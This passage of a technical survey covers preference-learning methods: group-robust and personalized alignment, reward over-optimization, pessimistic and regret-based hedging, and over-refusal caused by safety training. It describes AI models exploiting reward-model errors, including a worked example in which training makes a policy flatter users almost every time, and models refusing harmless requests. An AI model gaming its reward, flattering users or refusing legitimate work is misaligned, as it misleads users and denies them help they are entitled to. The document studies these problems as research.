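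Models also overfit small groups. In one of the Waterbirds models, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is its size, so that small groups get more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger $C$ overcompensated, making the model better on small groups but worse on large ones.

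Finally, the max-min solution depends on the choice of groups. Splitting a group can only lower the utility of the worst-off group or leave it unchanged, so finer divisions tend to make max-min more cautious. Dividing users by country also does not protect a minority within each country.

### Different answers for different groups

Personalization avoids much of the conflict by allowing different answers for different users. In the 80–20 example, a model with access to each user's group can give A to the majority and B to the minority. Everyone then gets a utility of 1, which no single policy for all users can achieve.

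If the model guesses the user's group correctly with probability $q$ and answers accordingly, each group gets an average of $q$. A model that guesses correctly 64% of the time therefore matches the max-min policy, and one that guesses correctly more than 80% of the time also beats the average from always giving A.

Brodkey and colleagues offer the strongest recent evidence that this can work with very little data per person. Their algorithm, GLHF, handles overlapping groups, such as women, parents and people over 50. It keeps a separate mix of responses for each group and serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for their groups. It guarantees every group the same distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population.

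One test of GLHF used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person in training. The highest distortion in any group, averaged over runs, was 1.08 for GLHF, 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. GLHF also had the lowest distortion for the population as a whole, so there was no sign that robustness across groups made the overall result worse. The methods that learned one mix for everyone raised average welfare above random serving but lowered it for several subgroups. In a second study, which used AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the corresponding distortions were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. Choosing among four or six fixed items is much easier than training a language model, though.

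At the scale of ordinary fine-tuning, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement learning algorithm that shares the GRPO acronym. The standard algorithm compares each response's reward with those of other responses generated at the same time, which favours dominant preferences. The modified version compares it with past rewards from the same preference group, and the paper reports faster training and higher rewards.

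Personalization requires more data. In the GLHF guarantee, accuracy for a group depends on the number of comparisons from that group, so reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons overall as for the whole population. The developer also has to collect or infer personal information that some users would rather not share.

Tailoring a model to a group can change more than the intended preference. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compared ways of steering models towards particular groups, and also measured behaviours related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Across 52 combinations of model and group, DPO fitted the group's opinions better than supervised fine-tuning in 83% of cases and stayed close to the original model on three social measures. Naming the user's demographic group in the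 prompt, the simplest form of personalization, changed the model's behaviour but barely improved the fit.

Some answers also can't differ between users. A summary for a whole team has to be one text. On factual questions, a model that tells each group what that group already believes serves none of them well.

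## Hedging against errors in the learned reward

Methods that serve different groups of users still depend on scores learned from a limited number of comparisons. When developers optimize a policy against a reward model, the policy soon produces responses unlike any that labelers have judged. The reward model's score, called the proxy reward, is partly a guess for such responses. To study these errors, researchers usually score the finished policy with a second, stronger reward model, whose score, the gold reward, stands in for human judgment.

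A developer can hedge by training the policy on the assumption that the proxy reward is wrong by a limited amount. This does not change the prompts, responses or votes in the dataset.

### The KL penalty as a game against an adversary

Ordinary preference fine-tuning already contains such a hedge. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, showed that maximizing reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to a game without the penalty, in which an adversary changes the rewards:

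$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}=\max_\pi\;\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\le 1.$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the amount the adversary takes off the reward of response $y$. The limit applies to $\Delta/\beta$, so doubling β doubles every change the adversary may make. (Brekelmans and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here.)

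Suppose the reference model writes responses A and B equally often, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy writes A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, so its expected reward is 0.73. The adversary's best move is to lower A's reward by 0.38 and raise B's by 0.62. Both responses then have a reward of 0.62, so the policy is guaranteed 0.62. This equals the original expected reward of 0.73 minus the KL penalty of 0.11.

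The adversary has to raise B's reward because the limit is on an average over the reference model's responses, so it can lower some rewards only by raising others. But training depends only on differences between rewards, and the adversary has erased the whole difference between A and B.

| β | Probability of A | Expected reward | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed reward if the policy always writes A |
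|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.56 | −0.39 |

An unhedged policy would always write A and receive a reward of 1. At β = 1, the price of robustness is therefore 0.27, and the benefit, which is the difference between the last two columns, is 0.31. At β = 0.1, both are close to zero.

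The guarantee covers only errors inside the adversary's set, whose size depends on β and the reference model but not on the reward model's accuracy. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in one response out of 1,000, and the reward model overrates flattering responses by 3 points. At β = 0.1, the adversary can take at most $0.1\times\log 1{,}000\approx0.69$ off the reward of a flattering response, so the guarantee doesn't cover this error. If the responses are otherwise equally good, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{30}$, and the policy flatters practically every time. At β = 1, the odds rise only twentyfold and about 2% of responses flatter, but the policy also follows real differences in quality less closely, as the table shows.

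### Over-optimization

The flattering policy is an extreme case of reward over-optimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) provides the standard measurements. As training moved the policy away from the reference model, the gold reward, which stood in for true quality, rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalled or fell.

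Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They treat the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of $N$ such draws is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can do roughly as well as one that picks the best of $e^K$ responses. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which only a share $p$ is relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The gain over the reference model is therefore at most

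$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, moving further from the reference model can't raise this ceiling but does give the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the ceiling by about 8% if every response is relevant, or by about 12% if one in a hundred is.

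To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then picked the response with the highest proxy reward from up to 8,192 candidates per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. A fit to $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so it is less certain which formula is right than that the growth is slow. Aouad and colleagues did not train policies or use human labels.

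DPO also over-optimizes, although it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the problem in DPO and two related methods, in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), DPO's win rate rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped well below its peak for every base model tested. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best version, because that loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's output.

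### Scoring with several reward models

If several reward models disagree about a response, at least one of them must be wrong. Developers can train an ensemble of reward models, for instance from different random starting points, and combine their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) discusses three rules for combining them that Coste and colleagues introduced earlier: taking the mean of the scores, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

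Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 1 while two give it 0. The mean is 0.8, the minimum is 0, and the variance is 0.16, so the variance rule with λ = 1 gives 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64. The minimum would still be 0 if only one model had given the response 0, and the mean doesn't reflect how much the scores vary.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one problem. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution $p$ that the ensemble approximates. The adversary from risk-sensitive control reweights $p$ towards low rewards, and here pays β per unit of KL divergence. The worst case is an effective reward,

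$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

which approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

so the variance rule is the Gaussian case with λ = 1/(2β).

For the ten scores above, which are far from normally distributed, the exact and Gaussian formulas give:

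| β | Exact effective reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At β = 0.05, the Gaussian formula gives a score far below 0, the lowest score that any of the ten models assigned. No reweighting of the ensemble could justify a score that low. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula as a default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from so few models. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71% with five models.

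Here β scales the penalty on the adversary, so a higher β means a weaker adversary and less caution about uncertain rewards. This is the reverse of the game that Brekelmans and colleagues describe, where a higher β means a stronger adversary. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the ensemble adversary for simplicity, but say that the two values can differ. If they match, halving β doubles the influence of the mean reward on the policy and quadruples that of the variance. Lowering β then gives the policy more freedom to leave the reference model, but also makes it more cautious about responses on which the reward models disagree.

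The derivation favors pessimism because it assumes an adversary, so it does not prove that developers should be pessimistic. Hahami and colleagues also model the same uncertain reward in a Bayesian way, with no adversary, and get $\mu+\sigma^2/2\beta$, which gives uncertain responses a bonus. The reason to assume an adversary is that optimization tends to favor responses whose reward the model overestimates.

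An ensemble can detect only errors that its members don't share. If all ten models learned from the same labelers that longer answers are better, they will all give a bloated answer a high score, and so will all three rules. Hahami and colleagues note that Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared failures in earlier experiments, and that taking the minimum sometimes did worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Hahami and colleagues also warn that training on labels that record only a winner and a loser makes the models' confidence unreliable.

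### Chi-squared preference optimization and pessimistic DPO

DPO's implicit reward for a response is $\beta\log z$, where $z=\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared preference optimization, which replaces $\log z$ with $z+\log z$. The margin becomes

$$m=\beta\big[(z_w+\log z_w)-(z_l+\log z_l)\big],$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ belong to the preferred and rejected responses.

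The extra term makes it much harder for the policy to move towards responses the reference model rarely writes. Suppose β = 0.1, training leaves the probability of one response unchanged, and another response has a reward 1 point higher. DPO makes the better response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. With the chi-squared term, it becomes only about 9 times as likely. This does far less damage if the extra point was an error in the reward estimate, but the policy also benefits much less if the point was real.

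This added pessimism leads to a better guarantee, as *SquareχPO* (2025) explains. The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the policy that the developer hopes to match. For a single prompt, the measure of coverage is

$$C(\pi)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the dataset. If the best policy always writes a response that makes up half the data, $C$ is 2. A policy that always writes a response found once in 1,000 has a $C$ of 1,000. The guarantee for chi-squared preference optimization involves only the coverage of the policy it is compared with, 2 in this case. The guarantee for DPO involves the worst-covered policy, because DPO might drift towards responses the data hardly include. For a bound that shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$ with $n$ comparisons, the larger coefficient requires 500 times as much data.

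The chi-squared guarantee assumes that the responses in the dataset came from the reference model. Many public datasets break this assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4. A response can then be common for the reference model but rare in the data, so staying near the reference model doesn't keep the policy near responses that anyone has compared.

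Barla and colleagues avoid the assumption with an ensemble of policies, a method called PEPO. They divide the comparisons into separate parts, train a slightly pessimistic version of DPO on each, and take the lowest probability any model gives each response. As a simplified example that leaves out a correction for each model's average, suppose one model gives three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The minimums are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, which become 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07 after rescaling to sum to 1. The last two responses, which one model rated much higher than the other did, lose probability to the first, which both models rated the same.

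In tests on UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the original Llama 8B model in 76.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 70.7% for chi-squared preference optimization and 69.7% for DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from the method's best pass through the data. Across passes, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed level, while DPO's fell. Splitting the data into too many parts reduced quality because each model learned from fewer comparisons.

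The theory behind PEPO covers only small tables of prompts and responses. For one prompt with ten possible responses and a 5% risk of failure, it requires 27 models, but Barla and colleagues needed only two or three in their experiments. The improvement may therefore come as much from the general benefits of combining models as from the proven pessimism. PEPO also runs several models to write each response and doesn't combine them into one model that developers can train further.

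Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response $y$ its own uncertainty radius $\kappa(y)$, which is larger for responses that labelers have rarely compared. In the worst case, the reward falls by $\kappa(y)$, so the hedged policy multiplies each response's plain DPO probability by $e^{-\kappa(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. With β = 0.1, a radius of 0.2 cuts a response's weight to 14% of its plain DPO value before rescaling. A radius shared by every response to a prompt changes nothing, because the rescaling cancels it.

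The evidence for this method is thin. In a small grid world with risky and safe actions, the hedged policy scored 0.609 against 0.570 for DPO and broke the safety constraints 73% less often. On a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, preference accuracy stayed at 58%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

All these forms of pessimism judge a policy by the reward it might earn in a bad case. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is often too cautious. They propose minimizing worst-case regret instead, where regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy for the same reward function. If everything the model could write turns out worse than expected, the policy's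 reward falls, but its regret need not rise, because no other policy would have done better.

For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. The adversary may change the rewards by a total of at most δ, added up over all responses. To reduce the policy's value, it takes the whole δ off the response that the policy writes most often, so the value-robust policy solves

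$$\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\Big\}.$$

To increase regret, the adversary can add the whole δ to one response. The best policy would then always write that response and gain δ, while the trained policy gains only $\delta\pi_i$. The worst-case regret is therefore

$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i,$$

and the regret-robust policy minimizes it.

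Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and δ is 0.5:

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Value-robust | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret-robust | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Each hedged policy is best by the worst-case measure it optimizes. The value-robust policy has a higher worst-case regret than the unhedged one, because it gives up half of A's lead and A may be even better than the proxy reward suggests. The regret-robust policy improves on the unhedged one by both worst-case measures, and its price of robustness, measured in proxy reward, is 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the value-robust policy.

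The value-robust formula penalizes the largest probability without regard to which response has it. Once it pays to hedge between A and B, the policy splits evenly between them, even though A has the higher score. The regret-robust policy gives B only as much probability as it needs to make $\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i$ the same for both responses. For A this is 1.0 − 0.35 = 0.65, and for B it is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. C starts at 0.2, well below that level, so it gets nothing. Wang and colleagues call this a water-filling rule, and it changes the policy gradually as the radius grows:

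| δ | Value-robust policy | Price | Regret-robust policy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.10 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.16 |

Both policies start to use B when δ passes 0.2 and C when it passes 1.4. At those points, the value-robust policy's price of robustness jumps, while the regret-robust policy's rises smoothly. A developer who sets δ slightly too high therefore loses much less with the regret-robust policy.

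Regret is a useful measure when a low reward means a mediocre recipe, because a developer will mostly care whether a better answer was available. But when a low reward means dangerous medical advice, the developer needs a minimum on the reward itself, since regret can be low even when every available answer is bad.

### When the proxy ranks responses wrongly

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-robust policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-robust policy with the same δ, provided the proxy ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly. The proxy can still get the sizes of the reward differences wrong. They show that the regret-robust policy puts at least as much probability on the top response, on the top two together, on the top three, and so on, which cannot lower the true reward if the ranking is correct.

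But if the order is right, as the theorem assumes, the unhedged policy gets the highest true reward because it always writes the top response. Neither hedged policy can do better. The theorem therefore shows only that a regret hedge gives up less true reward than the other hedge when no hedge was needed. It doesn't show that a regret hedge protects better when a hedge was needed.

The comparison can reverse when the proxy ranks the responses in the wrong order. Suppose the true values are 0.8 for A and 1.0 for B. The unhedged policy then earns 0.80, the regret-robust policy 0.86 and the value-robust policy 0.90. If A is instead worthless because it exploits a flaw in the reward model, and B is worth 0.8, the three policies earn 0, 0.24 and 0.40. Over-optimization often comes from such errors, where the policy finds responses that the proxy ranks far too high. Wang and colleagues also derive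 regret bounds that don't assume a correct ranking. These bounds suggest, but don't guarantee, that the regret hedge does better when the plausible best policies are similar.

### A test with a small language model

To compare the two hedges in practice, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. They fine-tuned a proxy reward model of about 184 million parameters on 20,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. The proxy then ranked 85.7% of new pairs the same way the gold model did.

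The regret hedge builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), with a group of 16 responses to each prompt. It adds a bonus to responses with a high proxy reward but a low probability. The "hard" version gives the whole bonus to one response in each group. The "soft" version spreads the bonus over the group, and Wang and colleagues combined it with a radius that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

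Each run made 300 updates, and each figure averages five random seeds. The gold and proxy rewards are improvements over the initial model, measured at the point where the gold reward peaked:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point | KL divergence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-robust, soft | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret-robust, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
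| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Value-robust | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

At their peaks, the soft regret-robust and value-robust policies both had a proxy reward about 0.25 below GRPO's. But the regret-robust policy's gold reward was 0.16 higher than GRPO's, while the value-robust policy's was 0.48 lower. A similar loss of proxy reward can therefore accompany either a better or a worse policy.

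Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other proxies. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed similarly, as expected when there is little error to hedge against. When the proxy agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimization was more severe and the differences between methods were clearer. They report that the regret hedge helped most clearly with the intermediate proxy.

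The comparison favours the regret hedge in several ways. Wang and colleagues chose its settings from a grid using the gold model's scores on validation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do. They don't describe a similar search for the value hedge. With a radius of zero, value-robust training should reduce to GRPO, which scored 1.27, so the result of 0.79 probably means that the radius was too large. The ensembles consisted of five small models with different designs from the main proxy, so their low scores may be due to weaker reward models rather than to ensembling itself. The hard regret hedge also did worse than both GRPO and PPO, so the details of the method matter as well as the choice of regret over value. Some of the soft version's gain may come from its bonus for unlikely responses, which encourages the policy to vary its answers more.

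None of the runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a regret hedge improves on the hedge most developers already have. The policies moved far from the initial model before their gold rewards peaked, reaching a KL divergence of 27 to 39. Picking the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a divergence of about 8. A moderate KL penalty might have prevented much of the baselines' over-optimization, or it might have stopped the baselines before they reached their peaks.

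The test was also small, with one half-billion-parameter policy, one source of prompts, and answers of at most 128 tokens. A gold reward model, itself trained on the Anthropic dialogues, scored the responses, and no people rated them. A policy that learned to exploit a weakness shared by the proxy and gold models would have scored well on both.

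## How training to refuse harmful requests spreads to harmless ones

Training that hedges against the worst case favours responses that cannot turn out badly. Refusing looks like such a response when a request might be harmful, so training a model to avoid harmful answers can also make it refuse harmless requests.

### When refusing is worth it

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $b$ the cost of refusing a harmless request, and $h$ the cost of answering a harmful one. Refusing has an expected cost of $(1-p)b$, and answering has an expected cost of $ph$. Refusing is therefore better when

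$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, so that $h = 99b$, the threshold is 1%.

If the estimate of $p$ could be off by two percentage points, a model that chooses the action with the lower worst-case loss refuses every request. Even a request it judges certainly harmless could be harmful with probability 2%. The loss from answering is then up to $0.02 \times 99b = 1.98b$, while the loss from refusing is at most $b$, so the model refuses. It also refuses every other request, because the estimate is higher. Letting the model randomize between answering and refusing barely helps, because the best mixture still has a 99% chance of refusing a request judged certainly harmless.

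Over 1,000 such requests, the hedge loses $1{,}000b$ if all are harmless and saves $1{,}000b$ if 2% are harmful. That loss is about as large as the loss from answering ten harmful requests. Like Soyster's method, the hedge assumes that every estimate is wrong in the bad direction at once.

Comparing worst-case regret is less drastic. If the probability of harm is 2%, refusing would also have had an expected cost, $0.98b$, and regret subtracts it. The table gives the estimated probability above which each rule refuses:

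| Possible error in the estimate | Worst-case cost | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 points | 0.51% | 1% |
| 1 point | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1.5 points | refuses everything | 0.5% |
| 2 points | refuses everything | 0% |

Refusal is the best worst-case choice because the loss from refusing never exceeds $b$, whatever the user intended, while the loss from answering can reach $99b$. Training that undercounts the loss from not helping favors refusal even more. Counting only a tenth of $b$ lowers the ordinary threshold for refusing from 1% to 0.1%. Leaving $b$ out lowers it to zero, and refusing everything is then optimal even without hedging against the worst case. A falling harm rate is therefore weak evidence of better judgment. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a paper on selecting preference data for safety training, notes that a model could lower its harm rate just by refusing more requests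 of every kind. For this reason, it also tests models on harmless requests and general knowledge.

### Which requests count as harmless

Most measurements of over-refusal use one of two benchmarks. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words in innocent senses, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories that models often reject. It also has a subset of especially hard prompts and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

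Both benchmarks label a prompt as harmless or not, but whether a model should refuse it depends on what share of the people who send it mean harm. If 2% do, refusing is correct under the assumptions above, yet a benchmark that labels the prompt harmless counts the refusal as an error. This matters for borderline prompts, though hardly for XSTest's Python question. Researchers interpret refusals of borderline prompts differently. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) attributes over-refusal to superficial signs of risk, citing a model that declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content". *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) treats over-refusal as a problem of resolving ambiguity, and holds that a model should consider the unsafe reading of a prompt without letting it determine the response.

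The measured rate of refusing harmless prompts depends strongly on which prompts are used. In *FalseReject* (2025), the same eight models refused on average 6% of OR-Bench prompts, 12% of XSTest prompts and 41% of the paper's own test prompts. *aiXamine* (2026) found models that did poorly on OR-Bench but well on other over-refusal tests. The prompts in these tests are also designed to be unusually difficult. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), the defences tested consistently refused a larger share of XSTest prompts than of 1,000 safe queries from real users.

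Papers also score refusals differently. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* includes partial refusals in its over-refusal rate, *DOG-DPO* counts each as half a refusal, and some papers just search the response for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

### Refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, March 2026) proposes an explanation for over-refusal. Suppose a model is trained to refuse a request for help making a testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but training links refusal to all of the request's wording, including "can you help me", "create a video" and "endorse my product". Xue and colleagues call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

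To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request without the harmful part. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. They also made three paraphrases of each trigger, increasingly unlike the original. For example, the third paraphrase of a request about legally retrieving documents from an office filing cabinet was a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

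They then fine-tuned models on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\alpha \times \text{loss on refusing harmful requests} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{loss on answering harmless ones}.$$

With α = 1, nothing in training rewards helpfulness, which corresponds to setting $b$ to zero. These are the refusal rates for a Llama 3 model whose safety training someone had previously removed:

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
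|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Paraphrase, level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Paraphrase, level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Paraphrase, level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

At α = 1, the model refused almost everything, so that column is weak evidence about triggers in particular. In the last column, where helpful answers had 80% of the weight, the model still refused 71% of the triggers, and the rate fell as the wording moved away from the training examples. A second experiment, with Llama 2 and a different form of fine-tuning, showed the same pattern. But before training, Llama 2 already refused 22% of the original triggers and only 3% of the level 3 paraphrases, so part of the decline may come from the paraphrases sounding more innocent.

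Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of ordinary questions with those of the triggers. The questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the questions it answered were to theirs.

If triggers cause over-refusal, then teaching the model to answer them should reduce it. Xue and colleagues tried this with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, and compared the result with training on about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The harmful examples were the same in both cases. For the same Llama 3 model, the results were:

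| Test | Before training | Alpaca | Trigger-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses ordinary questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refuses arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refuses OR-Bench's hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answers harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The small, matched dataset worked much better than the large, general one, although the model trained on it answered somewhat more harmful requests. Replacing the triggers with level 3 paraphrases raised refusals of ordinary questions from 21% to 60%, so the benefit depended on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* says refusals fall below the untrained baseline, but in its tables they mostly stay above it. The Alpaca baseline is also suspiciously poor, with the model refusing 96% of arithmetic problems despite being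 trained on thousands of helpful answers. A better choice of α might have narrowed the gap.

### Gradients that favour refusal

Models can still refuse harmless requests after training on correct answers to similar ones. To find out why, Chen, Hao and colleagues plotted Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal representations in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (October 2026). Harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky formed separate clusters at layer 13, but overlapped more and more in later layers. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so the network may still distinguish requests that overlap in them.

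Their second observation concerns gradients, which determine how each example changes the model's weights. Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients of different harmful examples are similar and add up. For a risky-sounding harmless prompt, define the model's preference for refusing as $m = \log\pi(\text{refusal}) - \log\pi(\text{helpful answer})$. Let $\bar g$ be the combined gradient of the harmful examples, and let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ be the gradients that would come from training the model to refuse or answer this prompt. A small training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the preference by

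$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\big\langle g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}},\; \bar g\big\rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is larger when two gradients point in more similar directions. If $\bar g$ has an inner product of 0.6 with the refusing gradient and 0.2 with the helpful one, a step with η = 0.1 raises the preference for refusal by 0.04. A hundred such steps would multiply the odds of refusal by about 55 if nothing counteracted them. Chen and colleagues measured the similarities on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the harmful gradients matched the refusing gradient better.

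The formula covers only the part of each update that comes from harmful requests. Training on correct answers to harmless requests that sound risky has the opposite effect, and which effect is larger depends on the number and weight of those answers. The paper's method, GOAL, removes from the gradients of those answers any component that lies along the main directions of the gradients from harmful requests. It also adds a loss that pushes the representations of harmful and risky-sounding requests apart.

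Researchers tested GOAL, a new training method, on three older models, using 200 harmful requests, 200 clearly harmless ones and 100 risky-sounding ones. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a helpful answer 26% of the time before training, 66% after ordinary fine-tuning on these 500 examples and 77% with GOAL. Its safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, was 96% throughout. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data and the rest from GOAL. On Gemma-7B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered compliance with the hard prompts from 62% to 58%, while GOAL raised it to 70%, so the method mattered more for that model.

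### Adversarial safety training

Adversarial training can make refusals harder to circumvent. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use a min-max problem much like the one for image classifiers:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big].$$

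The adversary changes the embedding of a harmful prompt $x$ by δ to make a harmful response more likely relative to a refusal. Training then changes the model to reverse this effect. The last term penalizes the model for departing from $\pi_0$, the model before adversarial training, on ordinary conversations. Only this term protects helpfulness, so λ plays the role of $b$.

An altered picture of a cat must still show a cat, and a small ε ensures this. Safety training has no such requirement, because the desired response is a refusal however the prompt changes. Hu and colleagues set the radius of Δ to infinity and limited the adversary only by its number of steps. In principle, the adversary could move a harmful prompt's embedding to where harmless prompts lie, and training would then teach the model to refuse there too. The KL term counteracts this on ordinary conversations, but those include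 few prompts that sound dangerous.

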